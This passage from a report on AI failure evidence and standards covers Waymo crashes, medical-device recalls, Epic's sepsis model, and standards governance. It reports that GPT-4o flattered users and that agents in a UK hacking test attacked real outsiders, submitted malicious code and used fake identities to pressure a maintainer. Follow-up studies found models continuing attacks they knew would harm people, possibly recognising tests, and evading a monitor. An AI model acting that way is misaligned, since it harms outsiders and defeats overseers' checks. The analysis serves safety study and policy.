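In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison. Over roughly 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer for Waymo (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that driverless crash data are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Still, an outside body has now also found a large advantage for Waymo. The evidence on deaths is weaker, since 271 million miles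 is only about how far a fleet with no deaths would have to drive to show that it matches the human rate.

Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November 2026. In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that the department had seen "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, but it also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. Potter's *Waymo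 Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* counts the California halt as the company's second on the state's freeways in 2026.

The 82% reduction in injury crashes is consistent with the ban. Entering a closure without hurting anyone doesn't count as an injury crash. A rare condition also has little effect on an average, even if the system handles it terribly. Suppose one mile in 100,000 ran through a closure, and the cars injured someone every 100 miles there. Over 271 million miles, that would add about 27 injury crashes, and the reduction would still be 79%.

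Any developer would expect roadworks, and Waymo had already tried to stop its cars from entering closed lanes, so by November this was a known hazard in the terms of ISO 21448. The standard covered it, but the fix evidently did not work at every closure. A UL 4600-style indicator that counted entries into closed lanes would have recorded the problem before anyone was hurt.

Waymo probably did not foresee a failure in December 2023, when two of its cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and Waymo's software wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. Both cars ran the same software, so the second repeated the first's mistake, whereas a second human driver might well have steered around the pickup. Waymo recalled and updated the software. It issued more recalls in 2024 and 2025, after its cars had passed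 stopped school buses and hit a utility pole, gates and chains.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Recalls also provide much of the public evidence about AI in medicine. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* examined 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised and linked 60 of them, or 6.3%, to recalls. About 8% of devices have a recall within five years, after allowing for newer devices that had had little time to fail.

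The study counted 182 recalls, but it treated each pairing of a recall number with a device as a separate recall, so one fault in software shared by several products counts several times. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls, covering about 935,000 units. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through the FDA's 510(k) route. Under that route, a manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a clinical trial.

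*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, a median of 1.2 years after authorisation. Clinical performance studies were public for 13 of the 43 (30%). *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* puts the share for AI devices in general at about half. If half of the 903 devices had a public study, roughly 3% of devices with one were recalled, compared with 7% of those without.

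This fits the idea that skipping clinical tests leads to recalls, but doesn't prove it. Older devices have had more time to be recalled and may have fewer published studies. Some types of device may be both harder to test and more likely to fail. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls* treats the link as unconfirmed.

A clinical study also provides evidence only about the patients it covers. Of the 13 recalled devices with a study, one had results broken down by sex and two by age.

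Developers could probably have imagined most of these failures. A maker of diagnostic software would list a wrong diagnosis as the first hazard under ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices. But the standard lets the manufacturer decide how much risk is acceptable, so a device could comply and still reach hospitals with little evidence of how often it was wrong.

### A sepsis predictor in someone else's hospital

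Epic, an American company that sells hospital record systems, also sold a model that warned staff when a patient was likely to develop sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used it before Wong and colleagues published a large independent test in 2021, which compared the model's past scores with the outcomes of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

Wong and colleagues measured how often Epic's sepsis model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but they found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). It still raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays, and about one alert in eight was correct.

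Part of the gap probably came from the definition of sepsis. Epic's definition relied partly on billing codes and doctors' orders, and a model trained that way can learn to predict that a doctor already suspects sepsis. Epic objected that the study had ignored the tuning hospitals do before turning the model on. But changing the alert threshold only trades missed patients against false alarms, and the 0.63 doesn't depend on that threshold.

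Finding this failure required only running the model on another hospital's patients and applying a stricter definition of sepsis. Epic had not needed FDA clearance for the model, and no standard in force required Epic or its customers to run such a test before deployment. A clause requiring each hospital to check the model on its own past patients would have exposed the problem at little expense, since the hospitals already had the records.

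### The over-flattering version of ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, overly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the release.

OpenAI had combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model in training for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

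Before release, the update went through these checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for flattery | Did not exist as part of the release process |

OpenAI also ran safety tests that could block a release, but these dealt mostly with malicious users. It decided that the good numbers outweighed the testers' unease. The rollout began on a Thursday, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's background instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

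At least some people at OpenAI had anticipated this failure. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, and researchers were studying related problems. The company's published rules for its models explicitly discouraged flattery, but its tests did not check for it.

The user trial is the more worrying part for anyone writing a standard. Such a trial catches unpredicted problems only if the scoring counts them as problems. Here the score largely reflected whether people liked the answers, so flattery probably raised it. A larger trial would have made the score more precise without correcting this error.

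The general AI standards and guidance available in April 2025 would have helped only a little. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to have a process for assessing how its AI affects people, and NIST had published a voluntary list of generative AI risks that included emotional entanglement and over-reliance. An auditor could have used either document to ask whether OpenAI had considered flattery, but neither set a test for it or a threshold for failing.

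Afterwards OpenAI added flattery to its release tests and said behaviour problems would now block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative. The second change is sensible but hard to turn into a standard, because "some experienced testers felt uneasy" is not an objectively verifiable criterion. A standard could still require the company to record such objections and give written reasons for overruling them.

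### A hacking test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise in July 2026 in which AI agents had to break into a simulated network. To test the limits of what the models could do, AISI gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise.

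Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI catalogued, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

The behaviour lasted from 25 to 28 July. AISI was not monitoring the agents as they worked, and its security team noticed only because of an alert that data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert.

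AISI attributes the behaviour partly to its own set-up. In some runs, a badly configured prompt made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier experience had not suggested it needed to. It had also judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough. The exercise therefore relied on an unchecked assumption that the models would show restraint.

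AISI's own guidelines recommended matching the isolation to the test. OpenAI's 21 July disclosure of a comparable incident, noted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, was also a warning. A general testing standard like ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 would have added little, because testers using it rank the risks they have identified, and AISI says it had not anticipated behaviour of this extent and severity.

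#### How far the count can be trusted

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public instructions for other agents, and later agents found and used them. The 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 36%, which assumes independence, is therefore unreliable. The result also describes a model with open internet access and no hacking filters, which is not how most customers use AI.

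#### From one incident to a repeatable test

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run in a simulation with no internet access. They edited the notes the model carries forward from its earlier work to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Even with all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples when the notes had a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK".

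A standard would therefore be unsafe if it accepted a model's answers about its conduct as evidence of what it did. The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reached whatever conclusion allowed it to finish the task, but they present this as a hypothesis because they lack information about its training.

They then ran 100 simulated scenarios, several times each, and recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

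| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Each scenario began with a record of failed attempts at the task, which may have made an attack more likely, so the 60% figure doesn't apply to ordinary work. The differences between models are more informative. Mythos 5.1 is a later version of the model that scored 60%, so a test result for one version can be almost useless for predicting how the next will behave.

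The low figures also need caution. By the rule of three, no attacks in 300 runs would support an upper limit of 1%, but with only 100 different scenarios the safer figure is nearer 3%. Newer Anthropic models also noticed much more often that their behaviour was being tested, whereas Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models behave better or are better at recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret too.

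The test was nevertheless soon useful. It covered a failure that AISI had not anticipated when the incident happened in July. AISI ran the test on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released that model to the public, and published the results in September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, asked everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow a set of practices. Testers should run hacking tests without internet access by default and check the isolation before each one. They should also confirm that the task is solvable, state what is out of bounds, and have a monitor that can end the exercise. These practices amount to a small private standard, written in about a month, and an inspector could check most of them. However, the standard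 binds only Anthropic's partners and addresses only the kind of failure that had just happened.

### Failures that never reach the record

Failure rates for deployed systems depend on someone noticing the failures, and Anthropic's search of its own records shows that this can be hard. After OpenAI's July disclosure, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had got into real outside systems. The scan missed a group of transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth case, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

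A serious failure went unnoticed for about seven months at a company that had a transcript of it. A hospital or a recruiting firm is likely to keep much poorer records. Automated monitors can also miss failures. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the other incidents, because the model's written reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

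People also don't report every failure they notice. If one failure in ten reaches the manufacturer, and the manufacturer investigates after three reports, about 30 failures will have happened by then. If the failure is a missed collapsed lung, that means about 30 missed cases before anyone investigates.

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of uses as well as the number of failures. The recall studies count devices, so a scanner program that reads ten images a week has the same weight as one that reads ten thousand. There may be more reports about a popular device just because more people use it, and there are none about a bad device that hospitals leave switched off. Waymo's figures are more useful mainly because the company publishes how many miles its cars have driven.

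The product also changes while the evidence accumulates. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, so each version was in use for about ten weeks on average. Waymo's 271 million miles cover years of software changes. They are good evidence of how the fleet has performed, but weaker evidence of how its current software performs.

Finally, field evidence arrives after people have been exposed to the risk. In AISI's case, a careful maintainer kept the agent's attack from succeeding, and AISI concedes that the margin was sometimes narrow. A staged release limits this exposure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for staged deployment and live monitoring, because the most worrying behaviour of an earlier Anthropic model appeared only in monitored use inside the company, after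 a 24-hour review. That is a good reason to release a system slowly, as long as someone is measuring the right thing. OpenAI's small user trial was a kind of staged release, but it did not stop the flattery.

### What monitoring and reporting rules require

European lawmakers responded to these problems in Article 72 of the AI Act, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written plan for post-market monitoring and to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider must collect this data "actively", so the X-ray company can't just wait for complaints. It would have to ask hospitals for later diagnoses and compare them with what the system flagged.

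Article 73 requires the provider to report a "serious incident" to the authorities once it has established a likely link to the system. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. These duties apply only to high-risk systems.

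An incident is serious under the Act only if it leads to actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. By that definition, neither the cars in the closed lanes nor the attack on the software project would count, because nobody was hurt and the code never got in. The flattering model would count only if someone connected it with a serious harm to a particular person. (Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, but it also concerns incidents that have done harm.)

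American rules for medical devices go further and require manufacturers to report malfunctions that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Such near misses are usually more common than injuries, so they give earlier warning. Since 2021, a federal order has required companies to report car crashes involving automated driving. These reports supply much of the data behind the comparisons with human drivers, but the order does not cover a car that enters a construction zone without hitting anything.

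The European Union's medical device law also requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the rate of incidents that are not serious by themselves. Manufacturers choose the method for detecting such an increase and write it into their monitoring plan, so they too set their own threshold.

A company can meet this duty only if it knows how much people use its product. Suppose the X-ray company hears of 10 minor faults in one quarter and 16 in the next. If the number of scans stayed the same, the increase could easily be chance. If the number of scans fell by half, the fault rate more than tripled, and chance is a poor explanation. A company that records complaints but not the number of scans can't tell which happened.

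## Studies of standards bodies and of who sets the acceptable level of failure

Under most of the AI standards described so far, the provider sets its own limit on failures. This may be because committees can't agree on a limit in the time they have, or because they think the decision isn't theirs to make. Interviews, official inquiries and court decisions offer some evidence on both explanations.

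### Why the European standards are late

In May 2023 the Commission gave CEN and CENELEC 23 months to write standards of a kind that takes six years on average, and they unsurprisingly missed the deadline. Lawmakers were also still negotiating the AI Act when the Commission made the request, and the Commission had to amend the request in 2025.

The Commission, which had set the deadline, mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise. Its staff said so at a November 2025 meeting of Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), the CEN-CENELEC committee that writes the AI standards, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

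About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, two months before the first deadline. The European Commission later reported that the drafts' main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission had also considered using the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 to cover quality management under the Act, but decided against it, partly because "risk" means different things in the standard and the Act.

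Reaching consensus takes time as well. In December 2025, the drafters of the risk management standard were working through more than 400 requests for reconsideration. To finish sooner, they had set aside material for a catalogue of AI risks and planned to take it up as a separate project in 2026. This probably saved time, but a shared catalogue is one of the easiest ways for a company to learn about hazards that others have already found.

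Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), interviewed 50 people who write, use or compete with formal AI standards. They chose the interviewees for their variety, so the interviews don't show how common each view is among insiders. Some said that efforts to include more people had slowed the work, because newcomers who couldn't attend meetings regularly would reopen questions that the others had nearly settled. One interviewee estimated that it takes more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process.

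BusinessEurope (2026), the employers' federation, wants to speed up the review of standards before publication by focusing more on legal requirements and less on technical content. This might well save time, but an official who reads the technical content is more likely to notice problems such as a test with no minimum sample size.

### Shortcuts through the process

National standards bodies normally vote on a European standard twice, once at the end of the public enquiry and again on the revised text. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that the AI standards could skip the second vote if the enquiry went well. In that case, comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version of the standard. They also asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The larger working groups would receive these drafts only for information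 and final comments.

Suppose a national body points out during the enquiry that a robustness standard sets no minimum number of test cases. If enough other bodies vote yes, the standard can be published without one. If the Commission then cites it, providers that follow it get a presumption of conformity despite the known gap, at least until the next version. The Commission could still refuse to cite it, though it would be under pressure to avoid further delay.

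CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and the public enquiry remains open to everyone. They aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026, but the quality management draft failed its enquiry. The two new projects begun in August replaced the accuracy and robustness draft, which was due for enquiry on 11 February 2026.

On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed wider changes, which it says would cut the average time to develop a standard to four years. The Brussels Times reports that the proposal would set clearer deadlines and let companies use interim results to support their claims of conformity. Other organisations could contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised, and specifications written outside the formal system could be used more widely. The proposal would also clarify when the Commission may use "common specifications", a fallback for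 when standards aren't ready. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to consider it. Even four years is very long compared with the life of an AI model, as OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year.

### Who sits on the European committee

About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's November 2025 meeting, but the public can't find out whom they work for. The Commission says it doesn't know either, because the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. Under the code of conduct, participants who pass on what they heard need consent to reveal who the other participants are or whom they represent.

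Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, says a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission responded by citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. The full results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't check how many experts replied or how many of the "independents" are consultants with industry clients.

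Both sides could be right, because a headcount doesn't show how many hours each member works. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted people whom Big Tech pays to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Suppose a group has 12 members from outside industry who each work 5 hours a week, and 8 from industry who each work 40. Industry members would then make up 40% of the group but work 84% of the hours.

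Public money reduces this imbalance somewhat. In an average year, the EU gives €1.37 million to the consumer organisation ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS, €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC and €1.65 million to Small Business Standards. These grants cover all their work on standards, of which AI is a small part. Some also have real influence. For example, Small Business Standards leads the working group that drafts the risk management and quality management standards.

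The international AI committee run by ISO and IEC has 45 participating countries and 25 observers. Each country has one vote, and some interviewees said that large companies place experts in several national committees to influence more than one vote. Yet several developers of advanced AI, including OpenAI, were largely absent. Some companies may therefore have too much influence over the committees, which may also lack knowledge of the newest systems.

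### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory took its concerns to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. She opened an inquiry in September 2025. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, cites a 2024 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that harmonised standards "form part of EU law", even though private organisations write them.

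The campaigners wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to introduce rules like those for its own expert groups. The Commission replied that the conflict-of-interest rules for those groups would exclude companies that make AI, which have much of the technical knowledge. This is a reasonable argument against copying all of those rules, but a committee can publish its members' employers without excluding anyone.

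The Commission also argued that a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites the finished standard, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, Anjinho pointed out that the Court had ruled only on access to finished standards and had not decided whether the public should also see the minutes and the list of participants.

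The European Ombudsman closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged it to press the bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions. Her finding concerns the Commission's conduct, so it doesn't settle whether the committee is balanced or its drafts are good. The public still can't look up whether any expert proposed a maximum failure rate, or who opposed it.

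### Whether to leave new methods to faster institutions

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that standards bodies should concentrate on settled, "trailing-edge" matters and find partners for the "leading edge". A factory can build and test a shipping container from a standard that gives its dimensions and strength. A standard for advanced AI needs another layer of technical detail, such as specific tests, which goes out of date quickly, and ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to develop. Industry consortia such as MLCommons and government AI safety institutes can work faster, so a standard could require an evaluation and leave the benchmark to one of them.

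They considered two alternatives. The first was for new organisations to replace the established standards bodies, as the Internet Engineering Task Force largely did for internet protocols. But internet companies needed common protocols for their networks to connect, whereas an AI product works without a shared limit on failures. Companies therefore need outside pressure to adopt safety standards, and the established bodies already have links with governments and certifiers. The second was to make more use of the established bodies' fast-track procedures. These would still be slow compared with AI development, and the lighter scrutiny would make it easier for companies to capture the process.

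Their interviews focused on fairness in language models, and they don't claim the results apply to every subject. But the UK AI Security Institute's experience supports their point about speed. After its agents attacked real people in July 2026, the institute built a repeatable test, ran it on a new OpenAI model and published the results by September.

Critics of shortcuts worry about losing consensus, transparency and full participation, which KAN (2025), a German occupational safety body, considers "indispensable". *Common Specifications*, from the Swedish trade authority Kommerskollegium, argues that the consensus process produces broadly accepted standards and reflects the EU's commitments under world trade rules. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), from the consumer federation BEUC, calls for more public involvement, with public funding for civil society groups and free access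 to the finished texts.

A partnership with consortia could easily move in the opposite direction. Roberts and Ziosi note that these newer bodies work more closely with advanced AI companies than traditional standards bodies do. Whoever writes a benchmark also decides what counts as a failure. In OpenAI's user trial of its flattering model, the scoring rewarded the behaviour it should have caught. An industry benchmark could repeat this mistake without any bad intent.

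The objection is strongest where a benchmark defines harm. It is weaker for technical matters such as how to sample test questions or calculate a confidence interval, which faster institutions could reasonably handle. A public body could approve each new definition of failure before it counts towards conformity, although this would use up some of the time saved by relying on faster institutions.

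### Who should set the acceptance threshold

Working faster doesn't give anyone a better claim to decide how many missed collapsed lungs are acceptable. An acceptance threshold combines a value judgement with a calculation:

share of scans that are urgent × share of those missed × chance that a miss causes harm ≤ tolerated harm

Suppose a public authority decides that at most 1 in 10,000 scans may lead to harm because the system missed an urgent case, and 2% of scans are urgent. If every miss causes harm, the system may miss at most 1 in 200 urgent scans. If radiologists read the unflagged scans soon enough that only one miss in ten causes harm, it may miss 1 in 20. Doctors and engineers can estimate the share of scans that are urgent, the share of those that the system misses, and how often a miss causes harm, but they can't determine the 1 in 10,000 limit by measurement.

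The main argument against letting a standards body set the acceptable failure rate is that its members can calculate failure rates but were not elected to decide how much harm patients should accept. Many of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees doubted that standards bodies could handle questions of value, because these bodies are used to settling disagreements on technical grounds.

Laws and values also differ between countries. American employers use a "four-fifths rule", under which a hiring process may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. One interviewee said that using a standard based on this rule would be illegal in the United Kingdom. Countries could reasonably disagree about X-rays too, since a country with few radiologists might accept more misses to get urgent cases read sooner.

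If a standard doesn't set an acceptable level of failure, the provider makes that value judgement, with even less of a mandate than a standards body has. Anjinho recognised in her opening letter that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights, as well as technical ones.

The strongest argument for letting the provider set the acceptable level of failure is that it knows the product and its customers, and can set a different limit for a hospital with a night shift than for one without. But the provider also saves money if the limit is lax, while patients bear most of the harm and have no say. A committee that includes consumer groups and trade unions seems a better substitute for a public decision than one company's management.

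A limit set by a committee could still be worse than no limit in the standard. If the standard leaves the limit open and a company accepts missing 10% of urgent cases, an authority can argue that this is too many. But if industry experts get a 10% limit into a harmonised standard, every company that meets it gets the presumption of conformity. The case for letting committees set limits therefore depends on who does their work, which the public can't currently check.

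Regulators have a clearer mandate. They already set the limit on catastrophic failures in aviation, and Levy and Perl want a public authority to set the limit for AI too. That authority would lack the accident records that aviation regulators had. The Commission also says it is not allowed to interfere with the technical content of a standard that satisfies the law.

The Commission has some leverage because it decides which standards to cite. Its checklist requires reproducible tests and wording clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. A standard that lets each provider choose its own acceptable failure rate seems hard to reconcile with the second requirement, though its drafters could reply that a choice with written reasons isn't arbitrary. In February 2026, the Commission wasn't planning to write common specifications for the AI Act, but said it would reconsider if the finished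 standards fell short.

Elected legislators have the strongest claim to decide how much harm is tolerable, and they sometimes set numbers, such as blood-alcohol limits for drivers. They can't do this for every AI product, and a figure written into law is slow to change. In the AI Act, EU legislators used the word "acceptable" instead of a number. Legislators could set the tolerated level of harm for a few high-stakes uses, or give a regulator that task, and let standards bodies work out the failure rates and tests. People accountable to voters would then make the value judgement without needing to understand the technical details.

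### What American courts make of compliance

If a provider chooses a lax limit and someone gets hurt, a court may have to judge that choice. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, examined how American courts treat standards in such cases. They searched the legal database Westlaw and found 107 decisions with relevant discussion of industry standards. They wrote their own summaries of the cases, then used ChatGPT to look for further patterns and write a first draft, which they revised.

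They report that compliance with a standard is "almost never conclusive", and that breaking one is rarely enough by itself to make a company liable. The sample isn't comprehensive, and they didn't calculate how often compliant companies won, so this is their reading of the cases. Their reading agrees with long-established law. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, tugboats without radios missed a storm warning. Carrying a radio was not yet the custom, but the court found the owners negligent because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

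Courts in negligence cases usually treat a standard as a minimum. If a law includes a specific safety requirement, breaking it can be enough to establish negligence, but following it seldom rules negligence out. Product liability cases are often about whether a design was defective, and many courts let the jury consider compliance as one factor. But Pennsylvania's highest court confirmed in 2023 that manufacturers can't use compliance to show that a design is safe, because it shifts attention from the product to the manufacturer's conduct.

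Some state laws give compliance more legal weight. Michigan shielded the makers of approved drugs from liability, with some exceptions, until it repealed that law. Texas presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if a car meets federal safety standards, but an injured person can overcome this by showing that a standard was inadequate to protect the public. Federal law can also block state claims that conflict with it.

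In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a crash involving Autopilot, the judge let Tesla rely on a standard that classifies levels of driving automation. The jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million in 2025. That standard only defines terms, so the case doesn't show how a jury would treat a safety standard for AI. Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to be cautious with AI safety standards too, because they are appearing before the industry has had much experience of accidents.

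#### When the standard leaves out the failure

Courts also ask whether a standard addresses the risk that caused the injury. Suppose the X-ray company follows a standard that covers image noise and patient age, and its system then misses collapsed lungs in patients with a new type of implant. Its compliance would be a weak defence, because the standard did not cover implants.

The omission could also help the company because negligence generally requires that the harm was foreseeable. If no standard or risk catalogue mentioned implants, that is some evidence that nobody had foreseen the problem. This argument gets much weaker once the first failure is reported. A company that knows about the failure and waits for the committee to add it to the next version of the standard is in much the same position as the tugboat owners.

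A later standard can also count against a company, within limits. One court refused to treat a 1975 standard as proof of what an industry knew in 1974. Another let a plaintiff use a standard published after the product was made to show that a safer design had been feasible. If a future standard requires tests on patients with implants, a plaintiff might use it to argue that the company could have run those tests earlier.

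American providers therefore have a reason to look for failures that their standards omit. The incentive works only if injured people notice the failure and can prove its cause, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that software was at fault. It would also weaken if legislators gave companies that follow AI standards the kind of protection Michigan once gave drug makers. People harmed by a failure the standards omit could then have no claim.

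## Ways to write the limits of knowledge into a standard

If the standard in the last example had required the X-ray company to state that it never tested its system on patients with implants, hospitals could have kept those patients' scans out of the system. Committees can record such gaps in several ways, some of which apply to the standard itself and others to the claims companies make about their products.

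### Document types and verbs

ISO and IEC indicate how settled a subject is partly through the type of document they publish. Their current procedural rules, ISO/IEC (2026), set these conditions:

| Document | Vote needed among participating countries | Can contain requirements | Time limit for a first edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Two thirds in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes against | Yes | Review within 5 years |
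| Technical Specification | Two thirds in favour | Yes | Review within 5 years |
| Publicly Available Specification | Simple majority | Yes | Conversion or withdrawal within 6 years |
| Technical Report | Simple majority | No | Review within 5 years |

If a draft standard fails its vote, the committee can try to publish it as a Technical Specification. It can also publish competing specifications on the same subject, which makes clear that experts disagree about a method. A specification can become a full standard later. For example, ISO/IEC's *Measurement and guidance for quality evaluation of AI systems* is due to replace a specification from 2024.

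In Europe, only a full European standard can become a harmonised standard, so a company that follows a technical specification gets no presumption of conformity. A committee that is late on a Commission request therefore has a reason to publish immature material as a full standard rather than as a technical specification.

Within a document, the verbs show how firm each sentence is. Under the ISO/IEC drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. "Must" describes only outside constraints, such as laws of nature. If a standard says that a provider *should* report a confidence interval, a provider that reports none still conforms. KANBrief (2015), a newsletter on standards and occupational safety, warns that a careless choice of verb leaves unintended room for interpretation.

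Committees can use "shall" only for requirements that someone can verify, so the rules ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong". Nor can a committee specify a product's reliability if no known test can verify the claim "in a reasonably short time", even if the manufacturer guarantees it. A committee could require an X-ray system to miss at most 1 in 100 urgent scans, because 300 urgent scans without a miss can support that limit, but it could not require at most one failure per billion hours if the only test was to run the system and wait.

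Another drafting rule lets a standard leave the values of some characteristics to the supplier, who must then state them. The standard must specify how to measure and state these values, and the approach "is not acceptable in the case of health and safety requirements". ISO's draft on robustness testing lets each organisation set its own threshold, which is hard to reconcile with that restriction. A possible defence is that the draft is a general method and sector standards should supply the safety limits, but most of those standards don't exist yet.

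There seems to be little evidence on whether buyers notice any of this. A hospital manager who sees "TS" before a standard's number on a certificate may well not know that it means the subject is still under development.

### A declared operating domain

A provider can also limit its claim to a described set of conditions. A good declaration lists the conditions the provider tested, names the important exclusions and specifies what the system must do in any other conditions. It should treat every condition it doesn't mention as excluded, because otherwise the claim would cover conditions the provider forgot to exclude.

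Rules for automated driving contain the clearest examples. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, at first allowed the function only up to 60 km/h, on roads that had a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and were closed to pedestrians and cyclists. When the car is about to leave these conditions, it must prompt the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond within about ten seconds, the car must start slowing to a stop.

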